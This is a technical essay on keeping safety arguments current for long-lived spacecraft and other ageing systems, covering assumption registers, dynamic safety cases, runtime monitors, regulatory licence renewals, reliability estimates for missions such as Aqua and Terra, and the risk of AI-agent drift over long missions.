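| Simulated societies, Akkil and colleagues | 15 days | About 320 |
| Vending business, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Three weeks | About 230 |
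| STRANDS robots | 26 days (average deployment) | About 180 |

The figure for the simulated societies may be too high, because Akkil and colleagues describe the 15 days as real time in one place and simulated time in another.

Short tests can easily miss a slow problem. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance each day of losing its goal for good. It would pass a 15-day test 98.5 per cent of the time, but its chance of keeping the goal for thirteen years would be

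0.999^4,748 ≈ 0.9%

Operators could start a fresh session each day with the original instructions instead of running one agent continuously for thirteen years. No session would then last longer than the tests. But each new session would still need some record of earlier work, and Menon and colleagues showed that such a record can pass on drift. Operators could reduce this risk by passing on measurements and approved decisions but not the previous agent's reasoning.

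### Models that change faster than missions

The model tested in these experiments changed about every nine months. Arike and colleagues published results for GPT-4o in May 2025, Menon and colleagues for GPT-5.1 in March 2026, and Bai and colleagues for GPT-6.1 Sol in November 2026. At that pace, a thirteen-year mission would change models about 17 times.

Operators could avoid this by keeping one model, provided they have its weights (the numbers set during training) and a computer that can run it. They would then have to maintain that computer and its software, like the old ground systems that IMAGE's engineers had to rebuild. If the model runs on a company's servers instead, the company can withdraw it at any time.

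Frequent replacement also leaves little time to gather evidence. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one plan in 1,000 is dangerous, engineers need about 3,000 consecutive safe plans. If a rover drove 150 times a year, that would take 20 years. In nine months it would make about 112 drives. Even if all of them succeeded, the engineers could say with the same confidence only that the chance of failure was below 2.6 per cent per drive, which would allow nearly four failures a year. They could not assume that this record applied to a new model.

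Engineers can test each new model on thousands of simulated drives in much less time than real drives would take. Simulation is probably the only practical way to keep up with new models, but the results depend on how closely the simulator matches a rover that has been ageing on Mars. Using the model on Earth, where people can check each plan, is much safer than letting it control the rover directly.

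### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has had to deal with learned software that changes after approval. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

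Such a plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

A spacecraft team could borrow this idea for a narrow learned component. For the lander's temperature detector, a plan might have these rules:

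- Engineers on Earth may retrain the detector once a year.
- The new version must catch every recorded fault that the old version caught.
- It must run alongside the old version for three months before it replaces it.
- The alarm limit may move no more than 1 °C from its original value.

If the readings rose by 0.2 °C a year, the detector would reach the last limit after five years. The engineers would then have to find out whether the sensor or the box was changing before raising the alarm limit again. This check would prevent the detector from slowly learning to accept an overheating box.

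The testing rule would be harder to satisfy well, because spacecraft have few faults to test with. ESA's Mission 2 has 31 known anomalies. If a new detector caught 28 of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 98 per cent. A medical manufacturer can often collect cases from many hospitals, but a one-of-a-kind lander has only its own history. Engineers could add simulated faults, though these would cover only the failures they had thought of.

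A plan written before launch could not safely approve changes whose effects nobody could predict. It could cover retraining the same detector on newer readings, but not a new scientific goal or an instrument failure that changes what the remaining readings mean. Replacing one general-purpose language model with another would also need a fresh review, because even if the plan specified the tests, nobody at launch could know how a model built ten years later might fail.

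## Keeping the assurance argument current

A change control plan covers a single component, but a long-lived spacecraft depends on many other assumptions that somebody has to keep checking. Engineers can collect them in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. They usually call it a safety case if it is about safety. They start with a broad claim, such as "the lander can survive a fault while it is out of contact", and split it into narrower claims until each one rests on a test, an analysis or a stated assumption.

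Topcu and colleagues wanted assurance arguments to adapt continually as conditions change. This is laborious because the parts of a safety case depend on one another. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change requires many others. A weaker battery, for example, affects the calculations for heating, radio time and safe mode. Standards require operators to make such revisions but give little advice on how.

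### Assumptions with a check attached

One approach is to give every important assumption its own leading indicator, which *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) defines as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Leveson recommends recording, for each indicator, the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. The team should agree on the response beforehand, because people under pressure to keep a system running tend to explain away bad news.

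The team does some of this work before any warning that an assumption is failing. Shaping actions keep an assumption true, such as running a heater to keep a battery within its temperature range. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption to fail, for example by writing a plan for running on less power. A signpost is a foreseeable event that should make the team re-examine the assumption, such as a proposal to extend the mission.

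Leveson includes an assumption if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. Such estimates can be badly wrong. For the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries, analysts assumed one serious event in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the assumed rate.

Extending a mission can change the answer to Leveson's question even if the machine stays the same, as with the lander's clock counter. The team therefore has to recheck the assumptions at each extension.

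Collecting more data is a poor way to keep an assurance argument current. The space shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month just before the loss of Columbia, and Leveson reports that none of them helped to predict it. Even if each metric had only a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, managers would have had about six false alarms a month to investigate. After the accident, an analysis of NASA's reorganised safety management identified about 250 risks, most of which did not need continual checking.

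Assumptions about people need checks too. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. Safety depended partly on two air traffic controllers being on duty, and on airlines training pilots to obey the onboard collision-avoidance system if it contradicted a controller. Leveson found that the control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for some time, and that one airline's training had long differed from what the designers assumed. Apparently nobody was checking that the training took place.

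### A register for the lander

The hypothetical Europa lander's team could keep its assumptions in a short register. The figures here are invented.

| Assumption | Check | Threshold for action | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The battery holds at least 700 watt-hours | Timed discharge once a year | A reading below 760 watt-hours | Change tasks so that they need less energy |
| The electronics have received less radiation than in their ground tests | Read the radiation sensor every month | 80 per cent of the tested dose | Test spare parts on Earth to a higher dose |
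| No onboard counter will run out during the mission | List every counter before each extension | Any counter that runs out within two years of the proposed end | Correct the software and test it with the clock set forward |
| At least two people can diagnose a power fault | Rehearse a fault twice a year | Fewer than three people can do it | Train another person before anyone leaves |
| The onboard terrain model shows the ice to within 2 centimetres | Compare it with new pictures before each dig | A larger difference | Stop digging and rebuild the model |

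By year thirteen, some of these thresholds would already have triggered action. If engineers tested the electronics to twice the dose expected over five years, and radiation arrived at a steady rate, the lander would reach 80 per cent of the tested dose after eight years.

The battery entry shows how a team might reach a decision. The longest dig takes 450 watt-hours from the battery, and the lander needs another 250 in reserve in case it enters safe mode immediately afterwards. The limit is therefore 700. The test can be wrong by 20 watt-hours, the battery loses 20 each year, and the team needs a year to prepare and test a change. To leave enough time, it sets the threshold as follows:

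threshold = limit + measurement error + yearly loss × (years between checks + years needed to respond)

= 700 + 20 + 20 × (1 + 1) = 760 watt-hours

In year thirteen the test gives 755 watt-hours, so the true capacity could be as low as 735. At that capacity, the battery could fall below its limit in 21 months. The team decides to split the longest dig into two sessions and recharge the battery from the generator between them. The drill has to warm up for each session, so each one needs 250 watt-hours, and the limit drops to 500. At the present rate of loss, the battery would stay above that limit for nearly twelve more years.

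The lander will collect fewer samples, and engineers must correct the planner's energy model. Batteries can decline faster as they age, so the team starts testing them every six months and sets a new threshold of 550.

There is some evidence that a structured search finds useful indicators. Leveson describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where researchers used a related method to identify 43 warning signs. Staff were already using six of them, and the plant considered 14 of the others important enough to add to its safety system. The trial did not show that using the signs prevented an accident. Leveson also documented the assumptions behind an aircraft collision-avoidance system without unreasonable effort, but calls this anecdotal evidence.

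### Recalculating the risk

A register shows which assumption has failed, but not how much more dangerous the whole system has become. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the dynamic safety case, which is connected to measurements taken in operation so that engineers can manage safety throughout a system's life.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, work through the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard switches off the camera-based steering if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. In their invented figures, it works in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75 per cent. Operators then let the aircraft stray further before the switch-off, to move traffic through faster. Judged by the original requirement,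 the safeguard now works in only six of ten runs. The combined estimate is

(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

Denney and Pai put this figure, and a new estimate of how often the centre line is hard to see, into a model of how accidents happen. The chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, about 1.5 times the original risk, but the aircraft stays in the same official risk category. If operators also delay emergency braking, the chance rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the original. Operators could make both changes and still see no accidents for years.

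*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) sets out how people should respond when risk rises. If the risk is still below the approved target, they can improve the weak safeguard or accept the risk. If it is above the target, they should stop operating and reconsider the design. Some checks run during a mission, while the larger risk assessment is updated between missions. The supporting software is preliminary, and the worked example only illustrates the method.

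The averaging could be a serious weakness for an old machine. It gives every trial equal weight, although the latest ten suggest the safeguard works only 60 per cent of the time. A motor that worked 990 times in 1,000 and then failed ten times in a row would still score 98 per cent. Denney and Pai say that engineers need to keep checking whether their statistical model fits the data. For ageing parts, it would be safer to also calculate a separate estimate from recent trials.

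### Machines that reconfigure themselves

Updating the argument between missions may be too slow for a self-adaptive system, which changes its own configuration while it runs. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) proposes that people and the system should produce new evidence together throughout the system's life. Software uses observations of anything uncertain, such as noisy sensors, changing surroundings and the behaviour of operators, to update mathematical models of the system and check whether the system still meets its requirements. People add evidence that software cannot produce, and must be able to audit the result.

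*Architecting Trustworthy Self-adaptive Systems* (2019) describes a related method, ENTRUST, which produces a new version of the assurance case each time the system reconfigures itself. ENTRUST relies on model checkers, programs that search a mathematical model for ways to violate a requirement. Their results are only as good as the model, and Weyns and colleagues warn that a system's structure can change while its model stays the same. They also want evidence that the checking tools themselves are fit for the job. They offer a test problem for comparing methods, but results on it would be much weaker evidence than years of operation.

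The hardest of their requirements for a spacecraft to meet is probably that the new argument must be ready before the system does anything the old one did not cover. The Europa lander would be out of contact for 42 hours at a time, so nobody on Earth could review a new configuration during that period. Its engineers could approve a set of configurations in advance and have the lander wait in safe mode if it needed any other.

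### Monitors and safety indicators

Runtime monitors check a system's behaviour while it operates. A spacecraft's fault protection already does this, but engineers can also use monitors to find out which parts of a safety case no longer hold. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy choose what to monitor by looking for possible challenges to each claim and deciding what evidence would support each challenge. If a claim depends on a camera's view of the ground, for example, dark or blurred pictures would count against the claim. The monitor's output can trigger an automatic response or a review by engineers.

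Denney and colleagues describe monitors for the self-steering aircraft that estimate how likely it is to stray too far and detect unfamiliar images, such as a runway intersection with no centre line, giving the aircraft a chance to respond before it leaves the runway. Denney and colleagues also show how one failed check can affect the larger claims it supports. Under a strict rule, a larger claim fails if any of its checks fails. A permissive rule prevents the claim from failing as long as at least one check still passes. The permissive rule may suit a lander that has two radios and needs only one, but it could hide the loss of the spare, so engineers would need a separate claim that the spare works.

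Makers of autonomous vehicles use a similar idea. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, according to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024). Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. Engineers treat a measurement that crosses its threshold as evidence against the claim. Some indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents, and others give earlier warning, such as a rise in the number of objects a classifier is unsure about.

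Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tested one way to use these indicators in a simulated car that detects traffic cones around roadworks. In earlier tests the detector had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. During the simulated drives, a picture counted as a failure if the detector missed at least half of the nearby cones. The software grouped the pictures in tens and turned the number of good pictures, r, and bad ones, s, into three numbers that add up to 1:

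belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Ten good pictures give a belief of 0.83 and no disbelief. Eight good pictures and two bad ones give a belief of 0.67 and a disbelief of 0.17. The software combines these numbers with its previous confidence in the claim, then applies an extra penalty for any failures. Confidence therefore falls quickly after a failure and recovers slowly, which suits an ageing machine better than averaging its results over its whole life.

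Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could respond to a drop in confidence by adding human supervision while engineers collect more data or retrain the detector. To avoid overreacting to one bad moment, they could wait until the drop has lasted for a set period. Regulators would probably want periodic summaries instead of a live stream of data.

The simulation software knew where all the cones were, but a real vehicle does not have this information. A remote lander therefore cannot count the hazards its classifier has missed, and the same limitation makes some kinds of distribution shift hard to detect. The method also assumes that each group of pictures is independent, but a worn camera could cause errors in many groups in a row. Herd and Heinemann propose to study this kind of dependence in future work. They also suggest increasing the uncertainty when no new evidence arrives, which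 would be useful for a spacecraft whose last relevant test was on the ground thirteen years ago.

### What a monitor could have shown on MAVEN

MAVEN is a difficult case for all of these methods because its operators have reported no warning. Its project manager, Mike Moreau, said there was no sign of a problem in the week before the loss, according to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026). Its last pass behind Mars, on 6 December 2025, took only 20 to 30 minutes. Controllers then sent commands to restart its computer without knowing whether it could receive them, but nothing worked.

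A signal fragment that engineers later found in radio-science recordings showed MAVEN spinning at 2.7 revolutions per minute. NASA said the rotation indicated that MAVEN's orbit had been disturbed. The spin kept the solar panels from supplying enough power, and the batteries drained over several hours (Shah, 2026, *NASA ends MAVEN Mars orbiter mission after December communication failure*).

In June 2026, NASA expected the review board's final report later that year. Weitering's *On this day in space! Nov. 18, 2013*, an account of the mission published that November, gives no root cause. Dir.bg's *Сонда, която мистериозно замлъкна около Марс, остави последно важно откритие* says NASA expects the report by the end of 2026. The report does not appear to have been published by early December.

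Without a known root cause, we can't say whether a monitor would have given warning. If a part was failing slowly, the earlier telemetry might contain a change too small to trigger an alarm. Comparison with years of older data might reveal it, and Moreau's statement does not rule out such a change. If something broke suddenly while the spacecraft was behind Mars, there may have been no earlier change to find.

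Better detection on board might not have helped in either case. MAVEN entered safe mode, so its fault protection had probably already detected a problem. It needed a way to stop the spin before the batteries ran down. With faster analysis of the recordings, engineers on the ground could have learned of the spin while some power remained, but nobody has shown that a command could have saved the spacecraft.

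A register might have helped the team prepare. It could have listed the assumption that if a single fault sets the spacecraft spinning, safe mode can stop the spin before the batteries run out. Engineers could have tested this in simulation and repeated the test whenever the spacecraft lost equipment, as MAVEN did when each of its two inertial measurement units failed. NASA has not linked those failures to the end of the mission, so this example does not explain what happened to MAVEN, but it is a reason to check safe mode on other old spacecraft.

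### Looking in the wrong place

Engineers can monitor only what they have thought of and can measure. An F-16 from the US Air Force's Thunderbirds display team crashed in California after blades in its engine broke. The aircraft had flown the day before with no reported faults, but there had been earlier signs of trouble, according to *'Misaligned' fan blades, loss of thrust caused Thunderbird F-16 crash* (Military Times, 2026).

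In October 2021 a foreign object damaged the front of the engine. Technicians saw no damage in the fourth stage of blades, so they did not inspect the stages behind it. They later found damage in the first stage on three occasions, and foreign material in the fourth. The blades that broke were in the fifth and sixth stages, which are hard to inspect without removing and opening the engine. Investigators concluded that the 2021 damage contributed substantially to the crash, although they could not determine why some of the engine's adjustable vanes were misaligned.

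More frequent routine checks would probably have missed the damage, because they did not cover that part of the engine. The technicians had assumed that if the fourth stage looked clean, the later stages were undamaged. If someone had written down this assumption, the foreign material in the fourth stage could have been a reason to open the engine.

No team will write down every such assumption. When the indicators miss an accident or serious incident, Leveson recommends that the team find out why and look for other gaps of the same kind. Engineers can also monitor how well the indicators work. For example, if most of a lander's faults come as a surprise, its register is probably missing important assumptions, even if every entry is within its limits.

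### Alarm limits that move

Operators can also make an indicator useless by changing its limit. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, most likely to save money. Staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, so it could no longer give an early warning. In 1984 the plant released the chemical in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. An audit two years earlier had reported many of the faults that led to the accident, but the company had not made sure that anyone fixed them.

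A formal update rule can loosen a limit too. Denney and colleagues set the number of events to expect in the next k missions at k × p, where p is the estimated chance of an event in each mission. Suppose a fault occurred in 10 of the first 200 missions, so p is 5 per cent and the team expects five faults in the next 100. If eight occur, the new estimate is

(10 + 8) ÷ (200 + 100) = 6%

The team would now expect six faults in the next 100 missions. If the machine keeps getting worse, the allowance will keep rising, and each increase will follow the rule. Denney and colleagues guard against this by comparing the overall risk with a fixed target. Denney and Pai also keep counting failures against the original requirement after operators relax a safeguard.

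Some changes to limits are reasonable. The lander's team lowered its battery limit from 700 to 500 watt-hours because a new digging schedule had reduced the energy the lander needed. Lowering the limit because the battery could no longer reach 700 would have been a mistake. A good safeguard is to require a new calculation of what the machine needs, and approval from someone outside the operations team, before anyone changes a limit. The team should also keep the original limit on the chart so that newcomers can see how much the limit has changed.

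### How much evidence there is

Support for these methods still rests more on reasoning than on results. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, notes that supporters have justified even ordinary safety cases with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, December 2025), which uses robots that work alongside people as a test case, reports that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce". Herd and Heinemann's 2026 results come entirely from simulation.

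Losses are rare, so it would be hard to show directly that a method prevents them. Suppose 4 per cent of old spacecraft fail each year and a new method halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 spacecraft-years of operation with the method and another 1,100 without it. If NASA divided 45 extended missions equally between the two groups, the trial would take about 50 years.

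A quicker test would use missions that have ended. Researchers could give teams of engineers the design documents and operating history of a lost spacecraft, with its name removed and the records stopping a year before the failure, and ask each team to write a register. The researchers could then count how many teams included the assumption that failed, and how many other warnings each team would have had to investigate. They should include spacecraft that survived, so that a team could not do well by flagging everything. Deep Impact, with its suspected clock overflow, would be a good first case.

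## Deciding whether to continue and when to stop

With an up-to-date register, a team knows which of its assumptions have weakened, but someone still has to decide whether the machine should keep running and for how long. That decision needs a fresh assurance judgement because the launch-time evidence covers only the design life. The operators can draw on information the builders didn't have, including years of measurements and knowledge of which parts have already failed.

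### How NASA reviews an extension

NASA regularly reviews proposals to extend missions in a process called the Senior Review. NASA's *Call for Proposals 2026 Planetary Mission Senior Review (PMSR26)* (2025) invited only the Perseverance rover's team, which could ask for two more years. The team had to prepare budgets for high, middle and low levels of funding. A panel hears a 90-minute presentation, sends 10 to 15 written questions, and hears the answers at a second meeting.

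The rover's ability to do the proposed science is one of six main criteria, and the other five concern the value of the work and the team's scientific record. The proposal must also describe the rover's health, including its consumables, power, radiation damage, and electronic or mechanical degradation. A team could cover that list without checking a clock counter like the one suspected in Deep Impact's loss.

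Earth satellites have a separate review. In *Call for Proposals*, a draft for sixteen missions, St Germain (2025) asked each team to estimate how long its spacecraft would last and how reliable its end-of-mission shutdown would be after three more years. But St Germain recommended spending 45 minutes of each one-hour presentation on science and applications, which leaves 15 minutes for the spacecraft's condition and the budget. NASA's *ESD 2026 Senior Review for Extension of Earth Science Operating Missions* scheduled five days for the panel to hear the presentations. No panel can redo the engineering for sixteen missions in that time, so the review depends heavily on each team's analysis.

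St Germain also encouraged teams to accept longer data outages and more hands-off operation in return for lower costs. That trade is sensible if only a week of measurements is at risk, but worse if the outage hides a fault that could disable the satellite before its operators can dispose of it.

### Four ways to estimate a failure rate

Knapp (2019) describes how reliability engineers at NASA Goddard prepare for a Senior Review. They update the pre-launch reliability model for failures, wear and consumables. They then estimate the chance that the instruments will keep working and, separately, the chance that operators will be able to dispose of the spacecraft. For each part, they choose one of four methods.

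| Method | When engineers use it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Good as new | The part should not wear, as with most electronics | Keep the original failure rate |
| Increased wear | The part probably wears, but its model has a constant failure rate, as with batteries | Multiply the rate by 1.5 after five years in orbit, or by 2 after ten |
| Fitted Weibull | Enough parts have failed in orbit to show a trend | Fit a new curve to the failures |
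| Bayesian updating | There is some operating data, but too little for a new failure rate | Combine the original rate with the operating record |

The first method gives the same forecast for the next three years as for the first three. Knapp acknowledges that without wear or degradation trends, a mission's calculation could be the same as at launch. Such a forecast is defensible for a radio that has worked steadily for years, but less so for electronics near the radiation dose they were tested to.

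The increased-wear factor is rough because it stays at 2 whether the satellite is eleven years old or thirty. Doubling the hypothetical Europa lander's constant failure rate of about 1 per cent a year would give a 2 per cent chance of failure in year fourteen, but the wear-out curve that fits the same five-year specification gives 20 per cent. The *Tri-Agency Reliability Engineering Guidance* (2022), from NASA, ESA and JAXA, therefore limits such factors to parts that have shown no symptoms. Once a part has visibly degraded, engineers should use neither a judgement factor nor the good-as-new assumption.

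Bayesian updating treats the original estimate as if it were experience already gained. If the part has failed r times in T years of operation,

updated rate = (δ + r) ÷ (ρ + T)

where δ and ρ act like an earlier record of δ failures in ρ years. Suppose analysts gave one of the lander's pumps a failure rate of 0.02 a year, with a standard deviation half that size. Then δ is 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4, and ρ is 4 ÷ 0.02 = 200 years. After thirteen years without a failure, the updated rate is

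4 ÷ (200 + 13) ≈ 0.019

So one pump's good record barely changes the estimate. If fifty landers each had such a pump and none had failed, the estimated rate would drop to about 0.005. The method works best for parts that many spacecraft share, and a one-of-a-kind lander would have few of those.

Engineers then combine the parts in a diagram of what the spacecraft needs to work. They remove units that have failed and any that the extended mission no longer needs. The result depends heavily on which units they count as necessary, as the Aqua satellite's history shows.

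### Aqua's solar array

NASA launched Aqua, which studies Earth's water cycle, in May 2002 with a six-year design life. Its solar array has 132 strings, each a chain of solar cells. By the end of 2018, 16 strings had failed, and engineers calculated that the mission needed 66. Knapp fitted a Weibull curve with an extra term, γ, for an initial period in which no string fails:

R(t) = exp(−((t − γ)/η)^β), for t greater than γ

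The fitted values were γ = 60,710 hours (6.9 years), η = 456,520 hours (52.1 years) and β = 1.116. A β this close to 1 means the hazard rate rises only slowly after the failure-free period.

At the end of 2018 the strings had been in space for 146,040 hours, and at the end of 2027 they will have been there for about 224,900. The curve gives R = 0.857 at the first age and R = 0.727 at the second. For a string that was working at the end of 2018, the chance of still working nine years later is therefore

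0.727 ÷ 0.857 ≈ 0.848

and the expected number of survivors is

116 × 0.848 ≈ 98

Two of Knapp's tables are offset by a year, so one gives a reliability of 0.729 for 2027 and the other gives 0.743. The recalculation agrees with 0.729. The error barely affects the forecast, because the ratio of 2027 reliability to 2018 reliability is about 0.85 in either case.

With 98 strings expected and 66 needed, the array looks almost certain to be adequate. Knapp put the probability for 2027 at 0.999999993, which matches a calculation that starts with all 132 strings at launch. If we start with the 116 known to be working in 2018, the chance of falling below 66 is less than one in a trillion.

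Such a figure is not credible because it assumes that each string fails independently. In April 2019 Aqua lost two strings in one group, and NASA thought a meteoroid or piece of debris had probably hit them. Shared electronics are a bigger worry. Terra, an older satellite in the same programme, lost one of the units that transmit its solar power in November 2024. According to NASA's *The Earth Observer Editor’s Corner* (2025), the team responded by putting one instrument into safe mode, and it switched off another permanently the following spring. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single fault disabling half of Aqua's array, that risk would be at least a billion times larger than the calculated one.

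The requirement of 66 strings also went out of date. After Aqua's operators stopped holding its orbit steady, the orbit began to drift. This changed the angle of sunlight on the array, and the number of strings needed started to rise. *EOS Aqua Mission Operations Status* (Guit, 2022) projected that the rising requirement would equal the falling number of working strings in September 2026, at about 101. Knapp's curve gives only about a 29 per cent chance of having at least 101 working strings at the end of 2027.

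The curve has done fairly well. It predicted about 12 more string failures between the end of 2018 and the end of 2024, and there were 17. If the curve is right, the chance of that many failures was about 8 per cent, which is only weak evidence that the strings may be failing faster than expected. The change in the requirement mattered far more. In 2019 operators expected fuel to limit Aqua's life, but by May 2024 NASA (2024) expected power to run short first.

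In NASA's *Aqua Summary* (2025), Goddard's reliability engineers gave the electrical power system a 99.4 per cent chance of still working at the end of 2027. The flight team, however, calculated that the solar array could meet the spacecraft's minimum power needs only until 21 September 2027. The percentage accounts for part failures but not for the array producing too little power while its parts still work. A reviewer who saw only the percentage would think Aqua had a good chance of operating into 2028. NASA now projects that Aqua's science will end in September 2027.

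### Stricter rules for reactors and airliners

A NASA team has to make a case for extending a mission, but no general rule requires it to show that every original analysis still holds. US nuclear regulators do require this. A power reactor's first operating licence runs for 40 years, and many safety calculations assumed that period. For example, engineers might have estimated how often a pipe would heat up and cool down in 40 years and concluded that it would not crack.

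The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls such calculations time-limited ageing analyses. NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety* defines them by several conditions. The analysis must consider ageing, rest on an assumption tied to the current operating term, and support a conclusion about whether equipment can do its job. It must also matter to a safety decision and belong to the documents on which the plant's licence rests. An operator who wants to renew must list every one of them. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the online code of US federal rules, the operator must then show one of three things about each:

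- The analysis remains valid to the end of the extension.
- A new calculation extends the analysis to that date.
- The plant will adequately manage the effects of ageing.

The first is sometimes easy. EPRI's *Examples of TLAA Evaluations using 10 CFR 54.21(c)(1)*, from an electricity industry research institute, illustrates it with a crane in a reactor building. A crane designed for 100,000 lifts that will make only 10,000 in 60 years (invented numbers) needs no new analysis. Steel in a reactor vessel is more difficult to assess, because neutrons make it more brittle every year. The operator has to calculate the total exposure over the longer period and check that the steel will still be tough enough. In the third case, the operator might inspect a component regularly and repair it before it becomes dangerous.

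The standard for renewal is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep to the terms of its licence, which is less than proof. NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules in July. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* reports that the proposal would lengthen each renewal from 20 years to 40. Operators would then have to project some analyses much further ahead and would have fewer formal occasions to correct them.

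US aviation sets a firmer limit on how long large airliners may fly. Metal fatigue can start many small cracks in an airframe at once, each too small for inspectors to find reliably, and the cracks can suddenly join up. In 1988, part of the fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. The aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, and Boeing had designed it for 75,000. Under a rule the Federal Aviation Administration adopted in 2010, makers of large airliners must set a limit of validity in flights, flight hours or both. Up to that limit, tests, analysis and service experience support the conclusion that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. Airlines may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the regulator approves a longer one based on new evidence.

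An airline must retire an aircraft that reaches its limit of validity, or obtain more evidence, even if the aircraft is in perfect condition, because inspectors cannot rule out the kind of damage that the limit guards against. Spacecraft operators are in the same position with most of a spacecraft's parts.

### What would work for a machine nobody can repair

The nuclear list would transfer well. Suppose managers want the Europa lander to work until year fifteen. The life test on its dry-lubricated joint covered fifteen years of use, but JPL's margin rule would now require a test covering forty-five. The wet-lubricated bearing has already run longer than its life test covered, so neither part's analysis remains valid. Engineers would have to test spare joints on Earth for longer, or move the lander's joints less and watch for signs of wear. The list would also include the lander's clock counter,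 which only new software can fix.

A lander's list would need to be broader than a reactor's. The NRC leaves out equipment that the plant replaces on a fixed schedule. Nobody replaces parts on a lander, so its engineers would have to include every part whose age matters.

They would also have fewer ways to manage ageing, because they could not inspect or repair anything. Mostly, they could only use a part less and prepare to do without it. Aqua's operators have done both with a small door that opens to let sunlight into an instrument for calibration. By August 2025 the door had moved 4,322 times, against a design figure of 3,022. The team had cut its use from once a week to once every six weeks and had another way to calibrate the instrument if the door failed.

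A strict limit of validity would be a mistake for many spacecraft parts. Under such a limit, operators would have stopped the motor on Voyager 2's charged-particle instrument about eight million steps too early, even though a jam would have hurt nobody. A limit makes more sense for equipment that operators need to end a mission safely, since its failure may affect other people. For example, an Earth satellite could have a limit on its propulsion system but not on its cameras.

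A date alone would be a poor limit on the use of a learned component. Engineers might instead approve a terrain classifier for slopes up to 15 degrees and wheel wear up to a set amount, and require new tests beyond either limit.

### Keeping enough in reserve to stop

At the end of a mission, operators of an Earth satellite normally have to lower its orbit so that it re-enters the atmosphere, or move it to an orbit away from other satellites. They also passivate it, which means removing stored energy, for example by burning off fuel and disconnecting batteries, so that it is less likely to explode later.

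The usual target is at least a 0.90 probability of successful disposal. NASA, ESA and JAXA note that the US government also has a goal of 0.99 or better. ESA applies the 0.90 target to the whole disposal, while a French rule applies it to having enough energy for the manoeuvres. A satellite with full tanks could therefore meet the French rule even if its computer had failed.

ESA has acknowledged that the estimates of remaining life used in extension decisions were mostly based on consumables such as propellant, with little attention to reliability. *Reliability Model Supporting Satellite Life Extension and Safe Disposal* (Harrison Sanchez, Destefanis and colleagues, 2018) proposed a model that would also use data on how each unit is degrading.

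Disposal needs less equipment than science does. A satellite can manage without its instruments, but it needs power, propulsion, communications, a working computer and some control of its orientation. Suppose it has a 4 per cent chance each year of losing one of these. If everything works today, the chance of being able to dispose of it in two years is

0.96² ≈ 0.92

The satellite passes, so managers extend the mission. Two years later everything still works, the calculation gives 0.92 again, and the mission gets another extension. If managers repeat this five times, the chance that the satellite will still be able to leave its orbit after ten years is

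0.96^10 ≈ 0.66

So about a third of such satellites would end up stranded, even though every extension met the 0.90 target. Each calculation is correct for a satellite that has survived so far, but it leaves out the risk from earlier extensions. An agency can control the accumulated risk by setting a limit for the whole mission. NASA, ESA and JAXA suggest using life-limited items to set a latest disposal date that holds regardless of the calculated probability. They also recommend updating the limits with every extension, so the date protects the orbit only if managers need new evidence to move it.

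A fixed target avoids relying on the mission team to count all the harm a stranded satellite would do. Managers who weighed the benefits against the risk instead would have to estimate that harm. If another year of data is worth $10 million more than it costs to collect, and the chance of stranding the satellite is 4 per cent, the extension is worthwhile as long as a stranded satellite does less than $250 million of harm. But most of that harm would fall on other operators, whose spacecraft might have to dodge the dead satellite for decades, so the mission team has little reason to count it in full.

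Operators can protect fuel more easily than reliability. In late 2020 NASA stopped the manoeuvres that kept Terra's orbit in step with the Sun, to save fuel for the end of the mission. NASA's *From Terra to Terra Firma* projected that about 12 kilograms would remain after the burns that took Terra out of its usual orbit. Terra kept collecting data for years as it drifted. According to NASA's *Terra*, the agency set 1 December 2026 as the last day of science. Stopping the manoeuvres early made the data somewhat less consistent, but it let the operators choose when to end the mission.

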